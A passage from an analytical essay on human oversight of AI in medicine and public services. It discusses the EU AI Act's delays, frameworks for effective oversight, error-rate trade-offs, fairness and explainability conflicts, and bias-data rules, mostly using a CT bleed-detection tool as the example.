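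The case against postponement is that hospitals, insurers and welfare offices are already using these systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement. Postponement also rewards lateness, since standards bodies missed their deadlines and the companies that would have had to comply gained a year or more. The new dates are fixed, and the remaining standards may not be ready by then. The Commission had first proposed that the rules apply once standards and other support were available, and by the present dates at the latest.

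How much the delay harms people depends on which other laws protect them. Medical device law already requires clinical evidence, risk management and an independent assessment for the CT tool. For its patients, the Act mainly adds requirements for competent overseers, protection against automation bias and compulsory logs. People scored by a welfare office's software have no comparable product safety law, only data protection, anti-discrimination and administrative law. So the postponement is easier to defend for medical devices than for Annex III uses, and it makes sense that the Annex III rules come first. The grace period is harder to justify than the postponement in both cases. A private insurer could buy a pricing system in November 2027 and, if the provider never significantly changed the design, use it indefinitely without anyone having to meet the Act's requirements for human oversight.

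## Conditions under which a person can oversee an AI system

The AI Act does not define "effective" oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines it as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", such as less harm or fairer decisions. That is a sensible goal, but a hospital still deciding whether to buy the CT tool has no outcomes to assess yet. It first needs to know what would enable a radiologist to improve them.

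### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, work backwards from the aim of reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, they know about both the risk and the action, they are able to carry the action out, and they want to. An overseer is therefore effective if and only if they have four things:

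- Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A radiologist lacks it if dismissing a flag removes the box from the screen but leaves the scan at the top of the queue. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options".
- Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to notice the risk and choose an action. A radiologist lacks it if the software fails to process a scan and the screen looks just as it does for "no bleed".
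- Self-control is the ability to decide on any available action and follow through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can boredom, because attention drifts after hundreds of scans without a bleed.
- Fitting intentions are a real wish to reduce risks, balanced against other people's interests. A radiologist whose pay depends on the number of scans read may prefer not to look for the tool's mistakes.

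On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. So a hospital that gives radiologists no working controls, or no way to notice that the software has failed, can't fairly hold them responsible for the result. *Don't blame me* (2026) found a similar pattern in how people overseeing drones in an experiment saw themselves. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than participants who had one. Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, but overseers who feel like bystanders will probably intervene less.

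Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder the four conditions. Training can help with all of them. Time pressure mostly reduces knowledge, but it can also remove causal power if the chance to override lasts only a moment. Accountability can help or hinder oversight. Radiologists who have to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but if the hospital asks for a written report only when they override the tool, they may stop overriding it. Even a tool's reliability can weaken oversight, since it is rational to look elsewhere while nothing goes wrong, and people become careless after a long run without errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, recommends making the overseer's job stimulating and giving them autonomy in it, which can make good intentions more likely, though designers can't guarantee them.

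Sterz and colleagues deliberately used vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" in the definition, because a factory robot and a university admissions program need different amounts of control. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not try to settle how much is enough. A hospital can therefore use the conditions to find a broken control or an exhausted overseer, but not to determine whether a rested, well-meaning radiologist with a working override button will correct more errors than they introduce.

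### Oversight as the work of an organisation

No single person can supply everything that oversight requires. A radiologist can reject a wrong flag from an AI tool but can't retrain the model that produced it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes oversight as work that an organisation divides up. The framework came out of a week-long seminar in Germany in 2025. One of its worked examples is a tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans.

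When radiologists use an AI tool to find bleeds on scans, the work can be described in two layers, a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job of finding and reporting bleeds, the AI tool, the radiologists who use it, and the hospital's protocols and IT systems. The oversight layer contains the job of reducing the risks that arise in the task layer, the people assigned to that job, any software that helps them, and the time and communication channels the hospital gives them. The same radiologist works in the task layer when she reads a scan with the tool's help, and in the oversight layer when she rejects its output and reports a suspicious pattern.

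The oversight layer usually needs at least three parts.

| | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The reporting radiologist | Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators |
| What they monitor | Individual scans and outputs | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, IT faults | Audit findings, serious incidents, use outside the approved purpose |
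| What they can do | Override the output, ask for a second opinion | Retrain the model, limit it to certain patients, suspend it | Demand corrections, restrict the tool or withdraw its certification |

Each group repeatedly monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and checks the effects. A group can also pass problems on to another group. For example, if a radiologist rejects five false alarms from one scanner in a morning, she protects those patients without fixing the fault. Once she reports it, the safety staff can check whether other radiologists have had the same problem and stop the tool's use on that scanner.

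Gaube and colleagues set three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, overseers must be able to detect it, and they must interpret it correctly. In the case of the unprocessed scan, the information is unavailable if the screen doesn't show the failure. If the only sign is a small grey icon among a dozen others, the information is available but hard to detect. A radiologist who notices the icon but thinks it means "no bleed" has misinterpreted it.

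To intervene, an overseer must be capable of acting, which takes authority, skill, willingness and coordination with colleagues. The intervention must also be feasible in the circumstances. For example, a senior radiologist may have full authority to switch off an AI tool, but doing so isn't a feasible response to one false alarm if it also shuts down the system for viewing scans.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of success. In a handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. For example, radiologists return to the ordinary queue when the software crashes. In error detection, people find inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires people to rely on the AI appropriately, so that the person and the AI together perform better than either alone. A hospital should say which level it expects, because a team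 that manages handovers well may be poor at spotting a plausible wrong answer.

The framework is useful for finding gaps in a plan. The seminar group applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and diagnosis, which shows that it can describe oversight in very different settings. They did not test whether organisations that use it prevent more harm. The framework's agreement with Sterz and colleagues is weaker support than it looks, because Langer and Kevin Baum helped to write both papers.

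### When oversight adds more errors than it removes

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection is the branch of psychology that studies how people tell a faint signal from background noise, and here the signal is a wrong or unfair output. An overseer who tries to miss fewer wrong outputs tends to override more correct ones, and vice versa.

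Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 (5%) wrong. The overseer corrects 30 (60%) of those errors but also overrides 38 (4%) of the 950 correct decisions. The 20 remaining errors and 38 new ones total 58, or 5.8%, so the decisions would have been more accurate without the overseer.

In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. The final error rate is

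*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Oversight reduces errors only if this is smaller than *e*. Rearranging gives the break-even false override rate:

*f* < *e·d* / (1 − *e*)

With the figures above, the break-even rate is 0.05 × 0.60 / 0.95, or about 3.2%. This rate falls sharply as the AI improves. If the overseer still catches 60% of errors, it is 15% for an AI that errs in 20% of cases, but only 0.6% for one that errs in 1%. An overseer who clearly improved results with an early version of a tool could therefore worsen them with a later one.

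The calculation compares having an overseer with acting automatically on every AI output. It assumes only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. With more options, the overseer could replace one mistake with another, and the break-even rate would be lower. The calculation also leaves out the overseer's time and any longer-term benefit, such as noticing that the model has deteriorated.

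Most importantly, it counts all errors as equally bad, which is plainly false for the CT tool. In the earlier invented example, the tool missed 20 bleeds and raised 490 false alarms in 10,000 scans, an error rate of about 5%. Suppose the hospital used to treat the tool's outputs as final diagnoses, but now has radiologists review them, and that they correct 60% of each kind of error and wrongly override 4% of each kind of correct output. Missed bleeds fall from 20 to about 15, while false alarms rise from 490 to about 568. Total errors increase, but oversight is still worthwhile if a missed bleed is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. Many doctors would probably accept about 78 more false alarms to avoid about 5 missed bleeds.

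Signal detection theory also separates an overseer's skill from their willingness to override. The table takes the overseer from the first example and changes only how much evidence they need before overriding. (It uses the standard model, in which the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones.)

| Evidence needed to override | AI errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Final error rate |
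|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 77% | 10% | 10.7% |
| Moderate | 60% | 4% | 5.8% |
| Strong | 37% | 1% | 4.1% |

A person who is equally good at spotting mistakes in both cases can double the error rate or reduce it by almost a fifth, depending on how readily they override the AI. When the AI is usually right and all errors are equally harmful, the overseer does best by letting most of its errors through. This is an uncomfortable instruction to give a doctor, and a bad one where missed cases are much worse than false alarms.

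Another approach is to limit the overseer's choices. Sterz and colleagues describe software that offers a set of answers, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the set includes the correct one. If the set contains one answer, the decision goes through automatically. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks this has produced more accurate decisions than a free choice. The gain comes from reducing the overseer's causal power, so a design can improve results while making the person less able to stop a rare disaster.

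### Meaningful human control

People want oversight to make someone answerable for a decision, as well as to reduce errors. This concern was central to the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what the phrase meant.

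Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that putting a person in the loop is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has a causal role but no real control. Their alternative builds on a philosophical theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions if they can respond to reasons for and against them. Their account sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

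The first condition is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Suppose the CT tool moves every suspected bleed to the front of the queue. Some stroke patients without a bleed also need a fast reading, because doctors must rule out bleeding before they give a drug that dissolves clots. If the tool pushes these patients back, it fails to track the hospital's reason for having a priority queue, which is to treat the most urgent patients first. A radiologist could judge every flag correctly and still leave these patients too far back in the queue.

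The second condition, tracing, is that every outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. That person should understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for it. A manager who chose the tool's threshold after studying how many bleeds it would miss could meet this condition, but one who accepted the factory setting without asking about missed bleeds probably could not.

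Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers can and should combine greater machine autonomy with human control. Their account is more flexible than a rule requiring a human in the loop, but harder to apply, because a hospital can more easily check whether a radiologist signed a report than whether a tool responds to all the right reasons.

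In medicine, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, use the same term for something stricter. They give control to the clinician who meets the patient, because only that clinician can judge what is right for this patient as well as what is probable. They propose five requirements: clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces clinicians to follow an automated pathway, outputs are traceable and explainable, patients know about the AI, and clinicians keep their authority, including over the choice of tools. They mainly object that, in current practice, clinicians are held responsible for outcomes without a comparable understanding of the system or control over it.

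The case for clinical judgement is strongest where the patient's values matter, such as whether an elderly patient with a large bleed would want surgery. It is weaker for a factual question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether there is blood in the skull. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that clinicians have a duty to use a tool that demonstrably reduces errors, but not a duty to defer to it. They do not say how often a clinician may override such a tool before the overrides harm patients.

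### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation instead.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. A pilot pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The plane had pitched up so steeply that its computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed, so lowering the nose seemed to trigger it. The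 two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots monitor more than they steer. The French investigators listed system feedback and training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot is left to blame. The CT tool creates a similar risk, because a missed bleed within its stated error rate does not count as a malfunction.

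People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, made the display show that no dose had been delivered when one had. Technicians repeated the treatment, and patients received massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that crumple zones are more likely when an accident becomes public immediately and the operator could see that something was wrong. Her few cases can't show how often crumple zones occur, and they concern public blame more than legal liability. She accepts that the operators made real mistakes, but objects to explanations that consider only those mistakes.

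### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that the law can encourage this shift of blame. Of the 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies he examined, 20 restrict decisions made without human involvement, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. Almost none, he argues, rest on evidence that people can provide the oversight required. The vast majority of the research he reviews suggests that people can't do so reliably.

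His second, more original criticism is that a requirement for oversight makes a flawed system look safe, so agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have to fix or reject. They can then praise the algorithm when it works and blame the operator when it doesn't. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

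Green finds the same evasion in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because it would have been the same without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the presence of a judge doesn't resolve the court's doubts about the score's accuracy.

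Some European guidance goes further and warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The warning could do harm because it pushes overseers towards overriding the algorithm on little evidence, which produced the worst error rate in the table above.

Green's remedy is to require the agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would publish a report arguing that the use is acceptable at all, that the decision does not depend too much on individual discretion, and that the algorithm is trustworthy. If the plan relied on human oversight, the agency would also have to show through experiments that people can perform it and that decisions improve. It could begin with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then test practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as the city council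 of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology.

One possible reply is that Green is too pessimistic about people. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed and point to operators who caught automated errors. Green himself calls the upper limit of human oversight an open question and suggests that it may help to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

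In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) largely accepts that overseers are fallible and designs institutions to account for this. He distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision as it is made from those who review it later, and applies principles from democratic government to both, including limited terms, collective decisions, transparency and a duty to give reasons. For the CT tool, a hospital might rotate the person who audits it and require a committee to justify keeping it in use. This could reduce individual failures, but it doesn't address Green's claim that even perfect oversight would lend legitimacy to an unjust system.

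Oversight is difficult to test in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take a lot of resources and have to cover many settings. In the override example, a hospital would need radiologists' decisions on about 3,600 correct outputs to distinguish a false override rate of 4% from the break-even rate of 3.2% by the usual statistical standards. A test with 300 correct outputs would still be worth running, because it could expose a false override rate of 10%, which would make the results far worse.

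Delaying the tool while the hospital gathers evidence also harms patients with bleeds if the tool would get them to surgery sooner. Even so, Green's burden of proof seems right where an agency defends a doubtful system mainly by saying that a person will check it, since the agency is then relying on an untested safeguard.

### Agents that act in many steps

Real-time oversight works only if a person can examine an output before it does harm. That is difficult with AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching records, sending messages and operating other software. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to arrange follow-up care for emergency patients, and the agent takes 40 steps for each patient. A nurse who spends 30 seconds checking each step would spend 20 minutes per patient, which may be longer than making the arrangements by hand. If nobody checks the steps,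 and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of patients will have at least one error in their arrangements.

Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several models or agents interact, because their combined behaviour can be hard to interpret by looking at any one part. They suggest that such systems may also need containment, meaning guardrails that people set before deployment. In the follow-up example, the hospital could let the agent read records and book appointments, block it from changing prescriptions, and require approval before it cancels a scan. The nurse might then check two steps per patient instead of 40.

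This moves much of the overseer's causal power to an earlier stage, so whoever sets the limits must understand what the agent can do and foresee how it might go wrong. That could satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who allow the responsible person to be anywhere in the chain of design and operation. It fits less well with the stricter medical version, in which a clinician judges what is right for each patient.

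Limits on single actions can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. If the hospital lets the agent postpone an appointment by up to a week, for example, the agent could postpone the same cancer referral four times without breaking a rule. To prevent this, someone would have to think to limit the total delay, or regularly read the logs patient by patient instead of step by step.

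## Where the principles conflict

A system can't always meet every requirement that guidelines set. Some combinations of requirements are logically impossible, so no future model will achieve them. Others are beyond current technology or fail for practical reasons, such as a shortage of data. Engineers may eventually solve a technical conflict, but when the conflict is logical, a hospital has to choose which requirement to prioritise.

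### Fairness against fairness

The best-known conflict is between two measures of fairness, equal reliability and equal error rates. It emerged in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that the rating was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that is equally reliable for both must have different error rates for each.

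For example, suppose a medical test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in two groups of 1,000 people, but the disease is four times as common in group A as in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
| True positives | 180 | 45 |
| False positives | 80 | 95 |
| Share of positives that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |

The error rates are equal, but a positive result is much less likely to be right in group B. To make it right 69% of the time there at the same sensitivity, the developer would have to cut the false positives from 95 to 20, which requires a specificity of about 98%. Healthy people in group A would then be almost five times as likely to get a false alarm as healthy people in group B. Raising the sensitivity in group B instead would not be enough, because even if the test caught all 50 cases there,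 only 34% of its positives would be right.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *p* be the prevalence of the disease in a group, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate (1 minus the specificity), and *v* the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are right. Among *N* people, the test produces *Nps* true positives and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* false ones. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − *v*)/*v*, so

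*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

If *s* and *v* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too. The only exception among useful tests is one with no false positives, which may still miss cases.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed that gap by studying probabilities instead of yes-or-no results. They wanted scores to be calibrated, meaning that of the people in either group with a score of 30%, 30% have the disease. They also wanted people with the disease to have the same average score, *y*, in both groups, and people without it to have the same average score, *x*. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its prevalence, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to

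*p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*

For two different values of *p*, both equations hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. A test with no false positives fails this stricter standard because its negative results are not equally reliable between the groups. At 90% sensitivity, it would miss 20 cases in group A. These make up 2.4% of the people it cleared in that group, compared with 0.5% in group B.

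Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal across groups. The proof applies to any method of producing scores, so a doctor who estimates probabilities by judgement faces the same limit as software.

Since the conflict is logical, someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Chouldechova examined the options using data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones within two years. A score with equal false positive rates and equal predictive value for both groups would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She suggests it may sometimes be better to accept unequal predictive values, for instance by setting a different high-risk threshold for each group. That would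 treat people with the same score differently because of their race, which discrimination law may forbid.

The right choice depends on what follows from a positive result. If it leads to detention, people who would not have reoffended can reasonably object to a higher false positive rate in their group. For the CT tool, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time, while a missed bleed can be fatal, so equal sensitivity seems more important. Predictive value matters more for a test that leads straight to surgery, because each patient needs to know how likely their result is to be correct. A more accurate test also reduces the trade-off. At 99% sensitivity and specificity, a positive result in the example would be correct 96% of the time in group A and 84% in group B.

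The theorem does not justify every disparity. If the CT tool misses more bleeds in one ethnic group because the training data contained few scans from it, the provider can fix this with better data. Measured prevalence may also be wrong. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so rearrest is a poor measure of reoffending. Similarly, a disease can look rare in a group only because doctors seldom test its members.

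### Accuracy against explainability

A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or whose owner keeps its workings secret. Developers often add a post hoc explanation, a separate method that estimates which inputs mattered once the model has produced its output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that this is the wrong solution for serious decisions, and that developers should use models people can read directly.

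She mainly argues that the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy often does not exist. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team more, because it exposed mistakes in the data. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, yet she reports that a three-rule model based only on age and past offences predicts rearrest equally well. The longer questionnaire also allows more errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of the questionnaires will contain a mistake.

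Rudin also argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then reproduce the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model's outputs 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and even when it matches, it can give the wrong reasons. For example, a model that uses age and criminal history may seem to depend on race because both are correlated with race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Her objection concerns how the score works, so it doesn't explain away the unequal error rates.

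Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would probably keep black boxes out of nearly all high-stakes decisions. That is plausible for courts and welfare offices, whose data fit into tables with meaningful columns. It is less convincing for the CT tool, since a single pixel means nothing by itself and no short list of rules describes a bleed. She replies that developers can make image models somewhat readable without losing accuracy, but this is much harder.

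The philosopher Alex John London rejects a general preference for readable models, because medicine already relies on treatments it cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. London would treat a model much like a drug, with researchers testing it against standard care and hospitals using it only for tasks in which it has proved accurate.

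London and the supporters of readable models disagree about a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as lower-risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London answers that the network was right about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care. I agree, but a hospital still has to notice that mistake. A test on old records would only confirm the ranking, since the asthma patients in them survived more often. With a readable model, a doctor could see that it treated asthma as lowering risk before any patient missed intensive care because of it.

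Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues criticise explanations on different grounds. According to the summary in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they argue that explanations can help people understand a model in general but not judge a single output. Users often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. The box on a CT scan has this problem, since it looks the same whether the software reacted to blood or to calcium.

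Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. If a model that reads health records bases a warning on a patient's weight and blood glucose, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible reasons. They also reject the comparison with drugs, because only trained specialists may operate X-ray machines, and these specialists need to know something about how the machines work to control their failures. Explanations and trials are compatible, since a developer can use explanations to discard an implausible model before paying for a trial.

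Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that post hoc explanations are approximations, but point out that human experts' stated reasons often don't match how they reached a judgement either. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists became more accurate when they used heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* records a similar argument that inaccurate models can still be useful, giving the example of the ideal gas law, which simplifies how real gases behave but helps people understand them.

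The comparison with human experts is imperfect because a radiologist can ask a colleague follow-up questions and learn over the years whose reasons are worth listening to, whereas the CT tool always draws the same kind of box. Hatherley et al. also report a study in which post hoc explanations looked reassuring even for untrained models. An explanation that looks equally good whether or not the model works can't help anyone decide whether to trust the model.

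So the conflict is technical, and in many uses it may not exist. A hospital should choose the readable model when its accuracy is similar. When the readable model is less accurate, the hospital can at least count the extra errors. If a readable version of the CT tool had a sensitivity of 85% instead of 90%, it would miss 10 more bleeds a year, and its reasons would have to help radiologists catch at least that many to make up the difference. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* offers a useful test for the remaining cases. It argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it prevents people from ensuring that a model works on new patients, or makes clinicians and the model worse at deciding together. Local testing can address much of the first problem without the model having to explain its outputs. The second depends on how clinicians respond to explanations, which only experiments can show.

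### Privacy against fairness

A hospital can't find out whether the CT tool misses more bleeds in one ethnic group unless it knows its patients' ethnicity. But the GDPR lists ethnicity and health among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. The law protects these data more strictly than other personal data partly because people can use them to discriminate.

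Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, such as hospitals, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Legislators reasoned that deployers can also introduce bias, and that systems outside the high-risk category can cause harm too, for example when they score applications for public permits. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can look for bias before the high-risk duties begin.

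The processing must be "strictly necessary", and Article 4a sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect them, including by pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
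- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

These are sensible protections, but some make bias harder to find. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 200 bleeds a year occur in patients from one minority. The hospital could estimate a sensitivity of 90% in that group only to within about 13 percentage points, so it would want to pool its records with those of other hospitals. The fourth condition rules this out for data held under Article 4a. Read literally, it also stops the hospital from sending the records to the provider, which is the only party able to retrain the model. The hospital could still share totals, such as 14 bleeds flagged out of 20. The fifth condition causes a problem later, because a software update can bring back a bias after the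 hospital has deleted the data that revealed it.

Technology can help with some of this. In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own computers and sends out only the changes to the model. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out whether a particular person's data were included. *Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World* (2026), a review, describes both as promising but in need of rigorous validation. Noise is especially a problem for fairness, because an error of three patients hardly matters among 200 bleeds but can hide a serious disparity among 20.

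Europe's data protection authorities thought the proposal for Article 4a went too far. Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* reports that their opinion of 20 January 2026 treated the wider permission as a central concern. According to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*, they wanted to limit it to narrowly defined situations in which bias posed a demonstrably serious risk. The final text is looser. For deployers and for systems outside the high-risk category, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but the harm need not be serious. The authorities' version has a practical problem, because an organisation often can't demonstrate that a bias is serious until it has looked at the data.

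The conflict is mostly practical, and the law now allows a reasonable compromise but does not ensure that anyone uses it. Article 4a expressly creates no duty for hospitals and other deployers to look for bias, so a hospital that would rather not collect ethnicity data can remain ignorant of how well its tool works for minorities.

### Human control against better outcomes

Suppose a hospital finds that the CT tool causes less harm when it works alone than when radiologists can overrule it. This can happen if they reject too many correct outputs, and in some experiments AI alone has outscored doctors who were using it. Human oversight would then conflict with patient safety. A hospital can use evidence to establish whether it has this conflict, but deciding what to do about it requires a moral judgement.

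The case against keeping the radiologist in charge is that, if supervision leads to five more missed bleeds a year, some patients will die or suffer brain damage so that a person can make the decision. *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (London) and later work raise the concern that preferring a less accurate decision-maker, whether a person or a machine, puts patients at risk. A hospital would not keep using a less accurate blood test just because its staff liked to read the results themselves.

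One argument for human control is accountability. Patients and families want someone to answer for a decision, particularly when it goes against them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers decisions to stop treatment that doctors think can no longer help. Disputes often arise because families don't know what doctors expect to happen, or whether doctors are stopping treatment because it is futile or because resources are scarce. A black-box AI may be unsuited to discussing these questions with families, even if it predicts death more accurately than doctors do. The paper also considers the counterargument that greater accuracy might make up for this.

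But the manager who put the CT tool into use may be able to provide that accountability, as the account of meaningful human control allows. The case for a human decision-maker is stronger for a prison sentence or a refusal of benefits, because people are entitled to present their side to someone who can change the outcome.

Another argument is that the tool's average accuracy may not hold for rare cases unlike those in its tests, and that a faulty update could affect every patient at once. People may also have information that the software lacks. Rudin notes that COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current offence, so a judge has to consider it separately. Cinà and colleagues add that individual users can help detect unforeseen failures.

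How much this argument justifies depends on the size of the gains and losses. Suppose a tool working alone catches five more bleeds a year than it does with radiologists, but once a decade a bad update makes it miss 60 extra bleeds before anyone notices, of which radiologists would have caught 50. Over the decade, the gain and the loss are both 50 bleeds. If the hospital monitors the tool well enough to find the fault in half the time, the tool does better alone. Radiologists who seldom read scans without the tool may also catch fewer than 50. The possibility of rare failures is therefore a strong reason for monitoring and a fallback plan, but not always for requiring a human decision in every case.

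The third argument is that many medical decisions, such as whether to operate on an elderly patient with a large bleed, depend on what the patient values. But this supports the patient's control, and clinicians can override a patient's wishes as easily as they override software. For example, a surgeon who rejects the software's estimate of the patient's chances and operates without asking what the patient wants keeps full clinical authority but ignores the patient's autonomy.

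Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues say that patients should be able to choose between an AI system's decision and an expert's. A real choice must include the option clinicians like less. A patient who learns that the software working alone misses fewer cancers than a doctor using it may reasonably prefer the software, but a rule that a doctor must always make the final decision takes away that option. Another patient may accept a higher risk of error to have a person decide. Both patients need to know the error rates, which are different from the reasons clinicians or engineers want. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

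Patient choice has limits too. Someone who arrives unconscious can't choose, and no patient can opt out of a reordered queue without changing other people's places in it. A patient who chooses a doctor may also take up time that another patient needs. A hospital with good local evidence and close monitoring could justifiably let the software decide by default on the narrow question of whether a scan shows blood, and offer a human reading on request. For the decision about surgery, the software should supply an estimate, the doctor should explain it, and the patient or their representative should decide.

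## Experiments on how clinicians use correct and incorrect AI advice

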